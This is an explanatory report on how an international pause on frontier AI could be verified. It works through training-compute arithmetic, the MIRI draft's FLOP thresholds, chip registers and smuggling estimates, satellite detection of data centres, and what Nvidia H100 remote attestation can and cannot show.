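# What a verifiable international pause on AI could check about model capabilities

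## What a pause would promise and what would have to be checked

An international pause on frontier AI is a proposed agreement in which states would stop developing AI models more capable than those that already exist, either for some years or until they judged it safe to continue. No such agreement exists. Frontier models are the most capable ones, and a handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. As with earlier arms control agreements, a state that stopped while its rival secretly continued would be worse off. States would therefore want verification, meaning evidence of compliance that does not depend on taking the other side's word.

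Inspectors can use photographs of silos to check a limit on missiles. A pause on AI is harder to check because the parties would be promising not to increase capability, which is a property of software and can't be photographed. Most proposals therefore focus on chips, which inspectors can find. Whether a pause is verifiable then depends on whether a limit on chips and their use amounts to a limit on capability.

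### How computing turns into a model

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. The first stage, pretraining, usually takes most of the computing. A program feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, cut into small pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the parameters to make the predictions a little better. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Training and inference use the same chips, so finding a data centre does not show which of the two it is being used for.

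Capability means what a model can do when its users have the best available prompting, tools, tuning and running time. The definition is deliberately generous because a state that fears a rival's model cares about the most the rival could get out of it. One measure of capability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes on half its attempts. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) repeats figures from the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic cited in June 2026: about four minutes in March 2024, and about twelve hours for later models.

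The unit for computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Inference skips the correction, so it takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the many attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. A treaty that counts FLOP would have to specify which of these to include.

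The number of chips needed for a given amount of FLOP depends on how fast the chips are and how long they run. Chip speeds are usually compared with that of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. People express mixed stocks of chips as "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power. In a large training run, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, somewhat under half its rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data. Ten thousand H100s do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With a tenth of the chips, the run takes ten times as long, so a violator willing to wait can use a smaller, less conspicuous site.

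### What has been proposed

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They complained that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

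The meaning of "pacing" was left fairly open. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are created within a given jurisdiction. That definition does not include chips or FLOP, so if states promised each other this kind of control, any count of chips would be indirect evidence that they were keeping the promise.

Amodei set out a plan of his own in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. For agreements between governments he described four levels, which Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on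 safety*, list from the most feasible to the least:

1. a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons;
2. testing of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body;
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves;
4. a full "pacing" or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

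Amodei compared the third level to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison makes the speed limit look slightly easier to verify than it is, because a rate of self-improvement can't be counted the way missiles can. The levels also differ in what an inspector would need to show. Under a ban on certain uses, one discovered misuse proves a violation. Pre-release testing requires proof that the model tested is the model on sale, and it does not cover models that a state never releases. A pause requires the most proof, because each party has to show that the paused work is not happening anywhere on its territory.

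Amodei has been unenthusiastic about the fourth level. In a sequel at the end of November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. In the meantime, Anthropic offered something much smaller, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, according to *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A week after the sequel, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two positions are closer than they sound, because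 good verification would remove his first reason for opposing a pause, though not the other two.

Lifland takes the opposite view. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. One of the two models he names for such a deal is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

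### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft dates from November 2025 and goes well beyond slowing down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that halts progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades. Its main rules are numerical, and they use training FLOP, as some existing laws do when they decide which developers owe special duties:

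- The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold.
- Runs between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10²⁴ need the coalition's approval and take place under its monitoring.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ban would cover training runs smaller than those used for some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and too high a limit could be disastrous. They also expect that, with better algorithms and data, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a stronger model by the time a treaty takes effect than it does today.

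People could keep using existing AI during a pause, so data centres would stay busy. Inspectors would first have to determine whether a given set of chips was running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would initially need ongoing physical access to the chips, and that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later take over some of the work.

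At the H100 speed given above, the thresholds translate into time as follows.

| Size of run | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (Monitored Threshold) | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Strict Threshold) | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) | 18 days | 31 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 50 years |

A cluster of ten thousand chips is modest by 2026 standards, but it could pass the Strict Threshold in about three days. Monthly inspections would reveal little unless a device recorded what the chips did between visits. The same run would take five years on sixteen chips, which is presumably why the draft leaves clusters that small alone. But sixteen chips can reach the Monitored Threshold in under three weeks, so someone could carry out an unapproved run of that size in an ordinary office, a risk the draft seems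 to allow.

Scher and colleagues believe that their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that the political will is missing and that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it. They see a need for Chinese participation because an American pause alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly assumes a gap of about seven months between the best American and Chinese models.

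By early December 2026 the two governments had not agreed on anything close to such a text. They held their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A summit in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but it did produce a plan for a channel to handle AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Beijing had meanwhile dismissed Amodei's plan, which also urged Washington to keep powerful chips from China, as a Cold War script, according to the headline of Stan's report (2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November, Trump opposed global AI rules (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*), but he and Xi agreed that humans should take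 part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither the incident channel nor that principle requires anyone to open a data centre to inspectors.

### Declared and undeclared computing

If states had the will to pause AI development, inspectors would still have to check that they complied. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, splits the inspectors' task in two. They must show that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and that no undeclared uses exist. A declared use is one that a state or company has itself reported, ideally through technology that keeps its models and data secret.

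Checks on declared and undeclared uses each have two parts. For declared uses, inspectors check that the developer produced the model and its outputs in the way it says, and that the model, its data and its code have the properties the rules require. If a laboratory reports a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP under the MIRI draft, inspectors have to confirm that the run produced the model in question and stayed below the limit. A laboratory could pass these checks and still run a secret job on the same machines, so inspectors also look for undeclared uses. They check that the reported work accounts for all the computing at known data centres, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

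Three terms from nuclear inspection apply well to a pause on AI. *Correctness* means that what a state has declared is true, and *completeness* means that it has left nothing out. Completeness is harder to establish because an inspector can check a statement against a particular machine, but an omission may be anywhere. *Timely detection* means that inspectors discover a violation early enough for the other parties to respond. The response window runs from detection until the violation gives the violator a decisive lead, and it shrinks as training methods improve.

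How quickly inspectors must detect a violation depends on what the violator already has. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, so intelligence agencies would have some time to spot a secret site built from nothing. But a state that diverted 10,000 chips it already owned could break the MIRI limit in three days.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence. One relies on security features built into the chips. Two rely on separate devices, one tapping the network between chips and the other recording such things as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviewed staff, and national intelligence agencies. Refusal to cooperate can also count as evidence, since a treaty may define it as a violation in itself. They found a plausible way to overcome every obstacle they identified,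 but they expect that violators could circumvent the chip-based and device-based layers until research has made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their results would be less certain.

Baker and colleagues also work at a larger scale than the MIRI draft, dealing with the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the Strict Threshold. The smallest projects within the paper's scope are therefore larger than some that the MIRI draft would forbid, and methods that work well at the paper's scale may not be fine-grained enough for the draft's limits.

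### From a limit on compute to a limit on capability

The case for a pause that rests on chips can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Inspectors can locate all the relevant chips.
2. Inspectors can know what those chips are used for.
3. That use limits the capability of the models trained on them.
4. Capability does not rise much by other routes.

Therefore a verified limit on compute is a verified limit on capability.

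A state can cheat if either of the first two premises is false. If the third or fourth is false, the models get better even though every party keeps the rules and the inspectors truthfully report that they do. Baker and colleagues warn that even a robustly verified rule, such as a cap on training operations, needs a separate analysis to show that it addresses the concern behind it.

Objections to the first premise often cite the number of people who work on AI. Fudan University argues that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups. This objection has limited force against the MIRI draft, because most such groups own far fewer than the thousands of costly, specialised chips that frontier training needs, and Scher and colleagues count on a concentrated supply chain to keep track of new chips. The objection would be much stronger if small groups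 could pool their chips, or if frontier results came to need far fewer of them.

The third premise requires only that compute set an upper limit on capability, so that a developer held below a certain number of FLOP cannot exceed a certain level of capability, however skilled its engineers. Compute doesn't also have to predict how good a particular model will be. It is a poor guide to that, since many large training runs produce mediocre models.

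The proposals' own supporters doubt the fourth premise. Finke says that an upper limit on training compute will not pause AI development, even if the limit is below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms will keep improving the models. Scher and colleagues accept the point and add restrictions on research to their draft. That is reasonable, but it changes what inspectors have to look for. A new algorithm can start as an idea in someone's head and be first tested on a few chips, and Fudan University observes that outsiders can hardly detect such innovations.

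The word "much" in the fourth premise leaves some room for interpretation. A party that wants a few extra years for safety research might accept slow growth in capability, while a party that fears a surprise from its rival probably would not. The MIRI draft lets the coalition change its thresholds after the agreement takes effect, so the parties could lower the FLOP limit as methods improved, but they would soon have to change the other limits too. If the Strict Threshold fell tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP, the sixteen chips that anyone may own without inspection would reach it in six months instead of five years.

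## Counting chips and finding data centres

A rule that lets anyone keep sixteen H100s without inspection works only if inspectors know where nearly all the other chips are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips and data centres behind AI, estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were already running. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that growth continued, the total sold would be roughly 50 million by the end of 2026.

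Even an inventory that covered 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents would miss 200,000, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000, each of which could break the MIRI draft's limit in three days.

Inspectors can track chips from the factory or search for the data centres that hold them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend relying mainly on tracking chips. Very few companies can make the chips, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to spot.

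### From the factory to the rack

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the supply chain for GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) depends on. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

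An inventory would start with these companies' production records. Each model of chip needs a fixed amount of memory, so inspectors could compare the memory makers' sales with the number of finished chips. If the memory makers had sold enough memory for a million chips but the packaging plants reported 900,000, the companies would have to explain the difference. Outsiders can already attempt a rough version of this check with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which estimates how much of the world's logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use.

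The chip inventory works much like a vehicle register. The maker records each chip's serial number, and owners report when a chip moves, who receives it and at which site. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors track every new chip through testing and packaging until it is installed at a monitored site. States would refuse transfers to anywhere else by default, and a plant would have to stop production if inspectors couldn't track its output.

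None of this covers chips sold before the register existed. For those, inspectors need a baseline count of all the chips in use on a given date. Scher and Thiergart would start with declarations from the owners. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper adds that inspectors would also check the chips for tampering, and that they could start almost immediately because the work needs no new technology.

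Chips are easier to count because a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest is harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that about a million chips would still have no known owner.

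Public estimates cannot replace the makers' records. Epoch AI has to infer most of its numbers from revenue and prices. Its *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals that mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure, and it does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data compares its model's estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips shipped outside China by October 2025 with Nvidia's disclosed figure of 3 million. That is quite close for market research, but a gap of 460,000 chips would be a serious problem for an arms control inspector.

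When registration begins matters a lot, because the world's stock of chips grows so fast. If the stock multiplies by 2.5 in a year, 60% of the chips at the end of that year are less than a year old. If a register opened a year before a pause took effect, inspectors would not have to count more than half of the chips in the baseline.

Inspectors wouldn't have to recount every chip to keep the register accurate. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are gone. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So they have a 95% chance of discovering the loss by checking 0.3% of the chips. Sampling is much less effective at detecting small losses. To have the same chance of discovering that 16 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 17,000.

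Counting chips proved difficult in a real audit in late 2025. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese firms, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. At the US government's request, Nvidia tried to locate them. It found about 86,000 but couldn't find the other 50,000 (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but didn't give a number. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. Treaty inspectors would presumably require a list of serial numbers and a count by someone other than the seller.

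### Smuggled chips and Chinese production

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The smuggling that followed gives some idea of how many chips can disappear from sellers' records when demand is strong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

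Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many AI chips have been diverted. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or left legal channels. Correcting for false allegations and undetected cases gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each probably sells, which gives about 700,000.

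The weakest input is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 10% and 80%. Megaspeed's missing chips make up about 111,000 of the nearly 300,000 documented H100-equivalents. If Nvidia really has found them, the documented total falls by more than a third, though the model allowed for this. Other estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025).

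Customs records can also help inspectors trace chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, but it would give inspectors a place to start asking questions.

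If China joined a pause, it would have to declare its smuggled chips along with the rest, and it might do so willingly if the agreement let it keep them. Inspectors still couldn't check the declaration of those chips against the sellers' records, which list them as being in other countries. Beijing may also not know where they all are, since selling them is legal within China and much of the trade passes through small dealers.

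Chips from Chinese factories raise a separate problem, because inspectors would need access to those factories. Public figures on their output are poor, and Epoch AI takes its numbers for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, from outside analysts. Epoch AI says that the documented 300,000 equal about a quarter of what China had acquired through legal imports and its own production, which puts that total at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A single imported model, Nvidia's H20, accounts for some 220,000 of these. On these figures, China had made at most about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and probably a good deal less. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

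### Searching for undeclared sites

A chip that is missing from the register still needs a building, electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of data centres lists three features that together distinguish a large AI site from a warehouse in satellite images: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units, then uses that power to estimate the number of chips.

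They think about 80% of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google site in Omaha, they calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

When the map launched, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the compute delivered worldwide, Epoch AI reported at the time. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the worldwide total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

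Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and learns of most of them from company announcements, news reports and permits. A secret project would not provide these, so the 46% is not the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI also warns that obscure sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. At about one kilowatt per H100, 100 megawatts supports 100,000 of them, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. The mapping does show that outsiders can watch big, undisguised sites and judge their size fairly well, including some in China. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

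Smaller sites are harder to pick out. The descriptions and power figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the times are based on the H100 speed given earlier.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | What an observer might notice outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
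| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive | 9.5 months |

The ten-megawatt threshold comes from one piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to establish much, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

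Electricity records have much the same limits. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above ten megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check individually. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, among millions of other buildings with similar demand. Utilities would also have to hand over their records. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so thermal images can help show whether a known site is running, but a small site gives off little heat. Vibration and noise sensors only work close by, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site but can't be used to search a wide area.

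For small sites, inspectors would depend more on people and on paperwork such as invoices and building permits. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and these can expose almost any kind of violation, including those with no physical trace. But a small site has fewer employees who might talk. National intelligence agencies would combine all these sources with intercepted communications, though it is hard to judge from public information how small a site they could find.

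### How small a cluster must states declare?

At the speed given earlier, sixteen H100s do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, which is why they need about five years to reach 10²⁴. The same calculation, turned round, gives the cluster size at which a violation becomes possible:

number of chips = FLOP limit ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds available)

Whoever writes the declaration rule therefore has to choose a period of time as well as a limit. 79 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within a year. Sixteen would need about five years, so exempting them works only if nobody runs a secret project for that long or somebody reports it first.

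Other drafts set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and two that ban runs above 10²⁷.

| Limit on a training run | H100s that reach it in one year | H100s that reach it in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 16 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 160 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 16,000 |

If satellites can find undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, they can find any undisguised site able to break the 10²⁷ limit within five years. A site far too small for satellites to find could break either of the two lower limits. But the 10²⁷ limit allows runs a thousand times larger than the MIRI draft does, including many that its drafters would consider dangerous.

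The five-year figure for sixteen chips probably overstates the margin of safety. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's rated speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips spent the same share of their time waiting for data, sixteen of them would need about two and a half years. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips exceeds sixteen H100-equivalents. The calculation also assumes that nobody can combine several exempt clusters for a single run.

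### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a pause into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. For each task, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the run size or cluster size below which a policy stops working. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing the paper, Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) wonder whether every government policy has such a point.

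The paper supports a narrower claim, that only one of the three tasks, the search for hidden sites, clearly breaks down. This happens at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. With deliberate concealment, sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 might also go undetected. Chip tracking is "in principle threshold-agnostic", because inspectors record each chip individually whether a dangerous run needs ten thousand chips or ten, though it becomes more expensive as the number of potential violators grows. In the longer term, secret factories might produce simpler chips, but the paper predicts that these factories would be easier to find than the clusters they would supply.

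Otto and Koopmanschap conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This conclusion doesn't account for how long the run may take. Ten thousand H100s do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so a site just too small to find could complete a run more than a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could not enforce that limit by searching for buildings alone.

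The register would also help inspectors considerably, because a hidden site has to get its chips from somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track all new production, they need to search for hidden sites only to find chips that existed when the agreement began. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, so that hidden stock would wear out over a long pause, although better training methods could make up for some of the loss. The early years would therefore be the most dangerous, and the baseline count would matter more than anything inspectors did later. This depends on production tracking that works in every country with an advanced chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that it does, and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's records.

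### Chips used from abroad

Even a correct register shows little about who is using the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine its users, because cloud companies rent out computing over the internet. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a site it has otherwise analysed well, because AI companies rent from firms such as Oracle and Amazon on terms that are often secret. Verifying a chip's location from the delay of its signals would still not show who had logged in.

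ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report from October that cites the *South China Morning Post*, estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds in 2026, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is already higher than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Grunewald explains that such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. That test could be awkward to apply to a company like Megaspeed, which reportedly borrowed money from Alibaba, one of its customers, and put up its Malaysian business as collateral.

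A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this gap by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The rule is an export control that one country imposes on another, not treaty verification, but a pause would need something like it in both directions. Without customer records, a state could keep every declared chip at home idle and rent the computing for a forbidden run in a country that never signed. The records would show who had rented the chips, though not what the customer ran on them.

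### The ceiling that a perfect count would give

If inspectors did locate every chip and identify every user, they could multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time available to find the most computing that anyone could have done. For a country with few chips, this calculation would be enough to rule out a large training run. A state with forty H100s and no rented computing cannot finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year at the speed assumed here, and inspectors could confirm this without looking at its software.

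The major AI powers have too many chips for that. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could do about 2 × 10²⁹ useful FLOP in a year, enough for 200,000 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit. Unless most of those chips were switched off, the ceiling would rule out almost nothing. Even with the serial number of every chip in a data centre, inspectors would not know whether the chips had spent the past week answering customers' questions or training a new model, or how capable that model was.

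## What a chip can attest about its own work

Chips could supply some of the information that a register lacks. Modern data-centre chips contain a small secure processor that can sign statements about the chip with a secret key, and nobody can practically forge the signature without that key. A signed statement about a chip's identity, software or state is called an attestation, or a remote attestation when the party requesting it is elsewhere on a network. Inspectors who trusted remote attestations could check a chip every hour without entering the building.

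Proposals for checks built into chips often run four functions together.

| Function | What an inspector would gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Proof of which chip is answering and what firmware it runs | A signed report from an H100 |
| Tracking | The chip's rough location | Timing how fast the chip replies |
| Metering | The amount of computing the chip has done | A counter that the owner can't reset |
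| Locking | Control over what the chip may compute | A licence that runs out after a set number of operations |

The other three depend on attestation, because a location or a meter reading is of little use without proof of which chip it came from. They are also further from being usable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, including metering and locks, are the least mature.

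### One exchange with an H100

Nvidia built attestation into the H100 for cloud customers, who want to know that a machine they don't control is genuine before they send it their data. The company publishes few details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. It runs roughly like this:

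1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. The key is unique and permanent. Nvidia also issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a real Nvidia chip.
2. When the chip starts, it measures its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. To measure means to calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware at all. The chip combines its permanent secret with these measurements to make a second key, the attestation key.
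3. The verifier sends a challenge that contains a new random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip returns a report with 64 records of measurements and the nonce, signed with the attestation key. An owner can't reuse last month's report, because it would contain the wrong nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the one on the machine, and asks Nvidia whether any certificate has been withdrawn.
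6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means that the chip fails.

Nvidia supplies the key, the certificates and the reference values. A treaty body could store its own copies of all the public parts, but it would still have to trust that Nvidia created the originals honestly.

### What the report establishes

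The full list of possible results is in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. Apart from bookkeeping about certificates, an inspector can learn:

- that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product, which model it is, and its unique identifier;
- which versions of the driver and firmware it has, and that the measurements match the reference values;
- that it signed the report after receiving the challenge;
- whether secure boot is on, so that the chip starts only with approved firmware;
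- whether the debugging functions, which could give someone a way in, are off.

The latest version can also identify a chip's connections to the switches that link it with its neighbours, which gives a little information about how the chips are grouped. All this would help inspectors take an inventory. They could challenge every chip a site has declared, instead of asking to see 300 picked at random, and a missing chip would not respond.

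Nothing on the list describes the job the chip is running. Suppose one H100 is answering customers' questions while another is taking part in a training run that breaks the MIRI draft's limit. If they have the same driver and firmware, their reports will match except for items like the identifier, the nonce and the signature. Neither report would give an inspector a count of operations, a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory, or a test result for judging what that model can do.

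AI chips work under a general-purpose processor, or CPU, which can also attest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the CPU's part as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a remote party checks together with the AI chip's report. If inspectors had approved one program that could run a finished model but not train one, a matching measurement would be evidence about what the chip was doing. Most AI companies change their software too often for this to be easy, though. And if the approved software is a general-purpose system, its measurement at launch doesn't show what somebody ran on it later.

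### Finding a chip by the delay of its reply

The same challenge can show roughly where a chip is if the verifier times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a server at a known place sends a challenge and gets the signed answer within one millisecond, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip is at most 150 km away:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

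In practice the chip will be nearer than that, because light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to about 100 km. Cables also take detours, and the chip needs some of the millisecond to sign its answer. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip look further away, but can't make it look closer. This helps an inspector because someone hiding a smuggled chip wants it to look close to where it should be. With several servers, the verifier can narrow the search to the area where their circles overlap.

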